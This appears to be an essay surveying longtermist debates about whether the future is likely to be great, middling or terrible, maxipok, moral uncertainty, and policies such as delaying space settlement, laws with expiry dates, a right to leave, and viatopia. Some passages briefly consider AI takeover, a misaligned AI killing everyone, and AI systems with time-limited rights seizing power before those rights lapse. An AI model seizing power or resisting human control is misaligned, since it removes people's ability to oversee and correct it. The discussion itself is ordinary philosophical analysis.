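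Dichotomy could also be true if value has an upper limit that almost any surviving civilisation would approach. Forethought rejects this partly because there is probably no matching limit on how bad a future can be. There would then be a long tail of terrible futures instead of two clusters.

The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be far better than almost any other. A civilisation would then either adopt this use, which *Against Maxipok* calls "valorium", or achieve very little. Reports of extremely intense experiences weakly support this idea. But under the Weber–Fechner laws of psychology, perceived intensity grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that extremes are less common.

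Even if valorium exists, some groups could produce it while others didn't. If groups with 30 per cent of the resources chose the best use, the future would be worth about 0.3 on a linear view. The utilitarian who called 10 billion happy people per star mediocre had originally cared mainly about the chance of a fully utilitarian AI. A reader pointed out that an AI could use only half of the universe for utilitarian ends and still achieve about half of the possible value, and the utilitarian conceded that the original framework was wrong.

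Another objection to Dichotomy is that people are uncertain about value. If a future is worth 0.0001 on one moral view and 0.8 on another, someone who gave both equal weight might rate it at about 0.4, even if each view on its own divided futures into two clusters.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that dividing resources could support Dichotomy. Suppose 10,000 groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of choosing the best use for an equal share, and groups that fail produce nothing of value. Nearly every surviving future would then be worth between 0.007 and 0.013, so the future's value would depend mainly on survival. But this assumes that nobody can change the 1 per cent. Raising it to 2 per cent for every group before they separated would double the value of the future.

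Another commenter defended a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best outcomes leave less than 10 per cent of the possible value. The commenter would call these existential catastrophes, and also thought Forethought had treated a useful rule of thumb as if it were meant to be always right. If the commenter is right about how much value would be lost, maxipok is a better guide than Forethought suggests. But many of these futures could still be comfortable, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call them existential catastrophes.

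*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* briefly lists plausible reasons to expect middling outcomes, without arguing for them in detail. The writer expects the future to remain a compromise between many people and groups. AI might improve gradually and be much better at some tasks than others. Weaker AI systems could also make the world more resilient before a superintelligent one arrived. Alignment might be fairly easy, but people might still not pursue an ambitious moral ideal.

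### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The estimate of humanity's chance of surviving this century has the most direct support. MacAskill cites a survey of AI researchers and two forecasting projects as evidence that the chance is reasonably high. These are still opinions, and nobody can test them against past cases because humanity has never gone extinct.

The estimate of 10 per cent for flourishing depends much more on philosophical judgement. It comes mainly from Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments that few futures are mostly great and that people may not agree to aim for one. Evidence about institutions, technology and how people change their minds could improve our estimates of how likely different futures are, but not of how much each would be worth.

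Estimates of the chance of a terrible future also rest mostly on judgement. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that many people would have lives worse than death if they could end them, except where someone created suffering as a threat. This is reassuring only for those who have that choice. Farmed animals don't have it, and the owners of digital minds might not give those minds the choice.

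MacAskill expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bad things. In draft work, he estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If that raised d in the worked example from 1 to between 4 and 10, the terrible future's expected loss would be between 0.10 and 0.22, still much less than the disappointing future's 0.54. But if the chance of a terrible future were 10 per cent instead of 2, its expected loss would be between 0.5 and 1.1.

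The amount people would pay to address a problem is a partial measure of how much attention it gets. MacAskill and Trammell note that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. There is no comparable demand for, say, putting distant galaxies to their best use.

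MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times as hard to improve, so these two factors roughly cancel out. They also estimate that the problem is about 100 times as large, which would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. They claim only that it is at least comparable in value. That caution seems sensible, because they call their neglectedness figure a "rough guesstimate" and are least certain about how hard flourishing is to improve.

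### Choosing without knowing the right moral view

Moral uncertainty can affect even whether we should try to prevent extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that the value of preventing extinction depends partly on how someone divides their confidence between the total view and asymmetric views, which give bad lives more weight than good ones. It also depends on how likely global catastrophes are to cause extinction, because catastrophes that don't cause extinction would probably make the long-term future worse.

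The choice between Moorhouse and MacAskill's two options also depends on the moral view. The safety-focused option very probably leads to common-sense utopia, while the upside-focused one offers a good chance of eutopia but risks extinction and dystopia. If eutopia means the best feasible future and dystopia the worst, the options score as follows on their three moral views:

| Moral view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
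|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Someone who isn't sure which view is right has to put the views' scores on a common scale before combining them. The next table applies four of Moorhouse and MacAskill's methods for doing this to their figures. The middle columns give each view equal weight, and their scores are comparable only within a row. The last column shows how confident someone would have to be in the linear view to prefer the upside-focused option, if they split the rest of their confidence equally between the other two views.

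| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Confidence needed in the linear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 | 99.9% |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 20% |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to share | 167 | 1,667 | 8% |

The last row uses the pairwise method. The worst future scores −1 on the linear view and −10,000 on the view that limits only the good, so one point on the linear view has to count for 10,000 points on the other to give suffering the same weight on both. The two views with an upper limit give the best future the same value, so they use the same scale.

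The objection about the size of the reachable universe applies to each of the first three rows, so Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer either the pairwise method or the one that gives every view the same spread of scores. The second method requires an assumption about how likely different outcomes are. Under both methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think linear views should have more influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction.

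Under the pairwise method, someone 90 per cent confident that common-sense utopia was close to the best possible future would still have to accept a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia, which is an uncomfortable result. The simple average in the first row has the opposite problem, because someone almost certain of the linear view would have to choose the safety-focused option if they gave even a 1 in 1,800 chance to the view that limits only the good.

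## Policies that lower one risk and raise the other

Many laws and treaties that make a terrible future less likely also make a disappointing one more likely. In Forethought's example, a world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5 per cent less valuable.

Whether that government is worth having depends only on which percentage is larger, so people who expect the future to be better than extinction don't have to agree on how much better. If the risk were 10 per cent, they should accept the same government. In practice, nobody can measure either percentage well, and most people can probably imagine an attack more easily than a gradual loss of moral and political diversity.

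The loss would also matter less if people could dissolve the government later. With the original figures, they would need more than an 80 per cent chance of doing so before it did lasting harm. But dissolving it would bring back the danger from the weapons, unless somebody had found another defence against them.

Other safeguards involve similar trade-offs. A permanent ban on advanced AI would stop machines from taking over, but it could leave humanity in what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. A treaty limited to goals that every government accepts is unlikely to cause a war, but it will leave out anything that only some of them value. Conversely, letting many societies pursue their own ideals makes it more likely that one of them will find an excellent way of life, but also that one will create terrible suffering.

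*How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought (2025), describes several such conflicts in AI policy. Faster AI development in democracies would make it harder for an autocracy to dominate the world, but could fuel an arms race. A country with a long lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken, but could also use its lead to rule everyone else. Even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour.

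*Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that people who study existential risk will recommend measures that do more harm than good. It proposes that they state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and make their judgements more democratic. More scrutiny should make it harder to hide the downsides of a safety measure. It would help less if most people shared a mistaken fear of an unfamiliar but excellent future.

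### Popper and Berlin on ideal societies

The best-known arguments against aiming at an ideal society come from the twentieth-century philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasts "utopian engineering", which rebuilds a whole society to fit a blueprint, with "piecemeal engineering", which tries to remove the worst existing evils one by one.

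Popper thought a blueprint for a whole society would require strong rule by a few people, which would probably become a dictatorship. Rebuilding everything at once hurts many people, so the planners have to ignore complaints if they want to finish, including those that would have shown the plan was failing. Because they change so many things together, they can't tell which change caused which result. The work may also outlast the planners, and if their successors want a different ideal, people will have suffered for a society that nobody builds.

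In his 1947 lecture "Utopia and Violence", Popper added that no scientific method can settle which ultimate ends are right, so utopians with rival ideals must persuade each other or resort to force. He thought people could agree much more easily about concrete evils such as poverty and disease.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to the AI in Yudkowsky's story, because it can predict every complaint and so loses no information by ignoring them. But Popper's point about ends still applies, because the AI and the settlers disagree about what matters and the AI gets its way.

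Piecemeal engineering has limits too. It gives people little guidance once they have removed the obvious evils, and it relies on trial and error, which works only while they can still undo their mistakes.

Berlin objects in his 1988 lecture "The Pursuit of the Ideal" that the idea of a perfect society is incoherent, because genuine values conflict. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and strict justice may leave no room for mercy. No society could have all such values in full, and choosing between them means losing something of real worth.

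Berlin also thought that belief in a final solution to human problems was dangerous, because almost any sacrifice seems justified if it will make people happy for ever, even though the sacrifice is certain and the happiness may never arrive. He preferred compromises that would need constant adjustment, and thought people's first duty was to avoid extreme suffering.

None of this rules out a eutopia in the sense used here, which only has to come close to the best feasible future and could involve real losses. Berlin's view is a bigger problem for the scale from 0 to 1, which can't rank futures whose values have no common measure. His warning about sacrifice applies most clearly to linear views, which can seem fanatical for the same reason.

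### Maxipok and its critics

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", appears to avoid these dangers because it doesn't describe an ideal. He had earlier written that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing.

Maxipok takes account of drastic losses but not smaller ones, such as the 5 per cent in the example of the world government. To test it, Forethought restates it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action with 90 per cent of the greatest possible benefit might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible benefit from reducing that risk. Refusing the world government is a counterexample, since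 it is the better choice but does nothing to reduce existential risk.

Someone could defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because even world wars and global dictatorships eventually fade. Forethought replies that this would support a different rule, maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives. That rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because even if a misaligned AI killed everyone, its own civilisation would carry on. Anyone who thinks alignment matters for the distant future must therefore believe that values, as well as survival, can have permanent effects.

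Forethought would replace maxipok with a broader aim of avoiding bad lock-in and improving any that happens. It suggests prioritising "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Both the reduction in bioterrorism risk and the damage done by the world government would qualify.

The critic who called maxipok a useful rule of thumb thinks the fair test is whether it gives good answers more often than other rules do. By that test, showing that better actions exist isn't enough, because people also need a practical way to find them. The critic thinks Forethought has suggested alternatives without showing that following them would work better.

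Another critic argues that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should become permanent, or even on how to decide. Without such an agreement, people who felt sure they knew the right values might be drawn to a "pivotal act", a drastic step by one group that changes the future for everyone.

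This is a good reason to base treaties on shared fears. But governments that agree a disaster would be bad may still disagree about how to prevent it. All of them could want to stop bioterrorism, and some would still refuse to join a world government to do it. Preventing bad lock-in also doesn't always require agreement about values. Governments could temporarily forbid claims to other star systems because they disagree about how to use them.

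### Settling for "pretty good"

A writer on an online forum worries that if governments avoid catastrophe and one of them controls a superintelligence that follows its instructions, that government's leaders would use it only for ordinary purposes. They might never have heard of the idea of a long period of moral reflection, or might not see why it matters. Rival factions might block anything more ambitious, or earlier laws might forbid it.

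The writer thinks this could become permanent. The state might devote the future to some ordinary goal or lock in a rule against deliberately aiming at an ideal, or nobody might ever choose to aim at one. The writer expects public debate to concentrate on privacy and the future of work. If people discuss the distant future at all, they will probably imagine humans flying around in spaceships rather than ask what machines should do with the galaxies.

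Some choices that would lead to a great future might be too strange to win approval. Suppose twenty governments must all approve a proposal. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a familiar proposal, it would pass about 82 per cent of the time. If each had a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a strange proposal, the strange one would pass only about 1 per cent of the time, even if it were much better. Requiring unanimity would also stop most strange proposals that were terrible.

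A sceptic doubted that a "pretty good" future would be likely or stable, because many people who think seriously about the long term seem to want a great outcome, and their influence might grow. The writer replied that people who think about the distant future today are unusual, and that a more typical group would be less interested in an ideal.

The writer's argument is convincing as an account of how politicians might behave, but less so as a prediction about the rest of time. If later generations can reconsider, an unambitious start only delays them. The writer also equates success with optimising the universe, which an easygoing liberal would not accept. People who hold a linear view and expect early decisions to last therefore have the most reason to worry about a future that is only pretty good.

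### Delaying irreversible decisions

The most direct way to keep options open is to wait. Forethought suggests postponing widespread space settlement and slowing an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. Governments could ban large claims to space resources, require international approval for them, or agree on limits that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They could also require international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. This requirement might meet little resistance now, because hardly any government expects such a claim soon.

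Governments could slow AI itself by requiring safety tests for any system used in AI development, or by limiting the number of chips and power stations built each year. The main drawback is that people would wait longer for cures and other benefits, and some would die before these arrived.

Delay fails if somebody breaks the agreement. The United States and China might both prefer slow progress, but each could hope to overtake the other by secretly speeding up. Forethought is fairly optimistic because each country could probably detect the other's acceleration and respond. Detection is more likely to work for power stations, which are easy to see, than for improvements in software. If software progressed fast enough, a country might gain a decisive lead before its rival found out.

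China could end the race by letting the United States lead in return for a credible promise to share power and wealth. Forethought argues that the United States should also want this, since a guaranteed 80 per cent of a vast amount of resources is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting all of it. That is true for a government that values each additional unit of resources less than the last. For someone who values every unit equally, the two options are equally good, so the people who care most about the distant galaxies have the least reason to accept the deal.

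Waiting also favours some values over others. Forethought expects political leaders to favour a slower transition, partly because those who already hold power won't want to risk a new world order. Their support makes a delay more feasible, but the delay also protects their position, which may be bad for people living under a dictatorship. A ban on settling space gives people who want to keep the galaxies wild what they want for as long as the ban lasts.

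### Expiry dates on early rules

Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. He argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". Forethought similarly wants major new laws and institutions to lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. It thinks this would especially suit rules about AI rights and space resources, because nobody yet knows what the right rules are.

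Its example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding countries started with interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms made countries other than the United States more willing to join, presumably because they expected a chance to bargain for better ones. That chance would be worth much less if the leading country could use AI to become far more powerful before the terms were renegotiated.

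A fixed date may also come too late. If the economy could keep doubling every six months, it would be about a trillion times larger after 20 years, when its laws came up for review. Forethought therefore suggests that a law could expire after computers had done a certain amount of work. This would tie the date more closely to the pace of change, but whoever controlled the computers could bring it forward or delay it.

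Temporary rules make it harder for people to plan, and temporary rights for AI systems could be dangerous. Forethought argues that AI systems with rights would have less reason to try to take over. But if they knew their rights might end in 20 years, they would have more reason to seize power before then.

Renewal can also become a formality. The people who gained power under a law will often run the vote on whether to keep it, and they may have spent 20 years shaping what voters want. Requiring an active decision at least makes it harder for a bad law to survive through neglect.

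Each law also needs a rule for what happens if nobody can agree on a replacement, and that rule will favour somebody. If a ban on claiming star systems lapses, whoever can launch the fastest spacecraft gains the advantage. If the ban continues until everyone agrees to end it, any country that likes the ban can keep it for ever.

### Many societies with a right to leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a common framework under which people could live in very different utopias. Anyone may found, join or leave a community, and a community may be strict, religious or communist as long as it doesn't force anyone to stay. People may try to persuade others to share their ideal but may not impose it. The framework might appeal to many people, since the utopia that scored best in Karnofsky's survey was also based on freedom.

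A right to leave protects people without requiring anyone to decide which society is best. It can also reveal failures, because people leave places they dislike. But everyone else must tolerate communities they think are badly mistaken. The framework would also have to restrain anyone whose ideal required the whole universe.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals for life after advanced AI, treats the right to leave a society as the main safeguard in "liberal pluralist" futures. It points out that this right means little unless people have somewhere to go and can leave even if a far more capable AI wants to keep them. Distance could also weaken the right, since a traveller might arrive after a long journey between stars to find a society very different from the one they had chosen.

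Leaving also requires wanting to leave. Nozick recognised that children would need to learn about other ways of life. But a community that designed its children to be content could let them study every alternative and still have none of them leave. An outside authority might see this as domination, while the community might see any interference as an attack on its values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that disputes over religious education already take this form, and that advanced AI is unlikely to make them easier to resolve.

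Competition could reduce the variety even if nobody used force. If two equally large societies grew by 1 and 2 per cent a year for a thousand years, the faster one would end up about 19,000 times as large as the other. Its values would prevail, whether or not they made life good.

The hardest problem is how to protect the right to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains that this requires an authority that can overrule every society and that nobody is free to leave. Nozick also relied on a central authority to protect this right and settle conflicts between communities. States already do something similar, but an authority strong enough to restrain a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any state today. If it went wrong, it could impose a terrible future on every society. Even if it worked perfectly, it would permanently enforce the liberal belief that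 nobody may impose their ideal on others.

### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to one vision today "would be a great mistake". He proposes aiming instead for viatopia, an intermediate society that is on course for a near-best future. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground, where they will be better able to choose a destination.

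The essay accepts much of the case against utopian blueprints but considers Popper's alternative, always tackling the most urgent suffering, insufficient. Superintelligence would create many enormous problems at once, so people would need a way to decide which mattered most. They might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone following Popper's approach might choose speed, even if that made the long-term future worse.

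Forethought describes what viatopia would contain by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. Viatopia would also need to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time.

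Waiting and reflecting is worthwhile only if people learn enough to justify the delay. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that the delay may not be justified if humans are quickly losing their influence over the future. They might reach wise conclusions only after losing the power to act on them.

It also identifies a paradox. To make the risk of catastrophe very low, people may have to make irreversible decisions about world government, AI and space, which are among the decisions they wanted to postpone until they had reflected. For example, a world government that prevented bioterrorism would make the world safe enough for a long debate but reduce the variety of views in that debate.

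Viatopia could also fail because it is comfortable. A rich, free and peaceful society with little risk of catastrophe would look much like common-sense utopia, and its citizens might see no reason to go further. Nobody has a clear way to decide when reflection is finished, so the citizens could put off the larger questions forever. On a linear view, they would then lose almost all the value they could have achieved. One commenter suggests a partial solution, in which the conclusions of a thorough process of reflection guide the use of only some of the universe's resources. That share could achieve close to its full value even if everyone else ignored the conclusions.

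Forethought also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. This would protect debate from a dictator, but it would also entrench the values behind the debate, which not everyone shares. People whose ideal society is primitivist wouldn't agree that technological capability is useful whatever one's goals. Someone who believed God had already revealed how people should live would see a permanent institution for debating that question as a defeat for their view.
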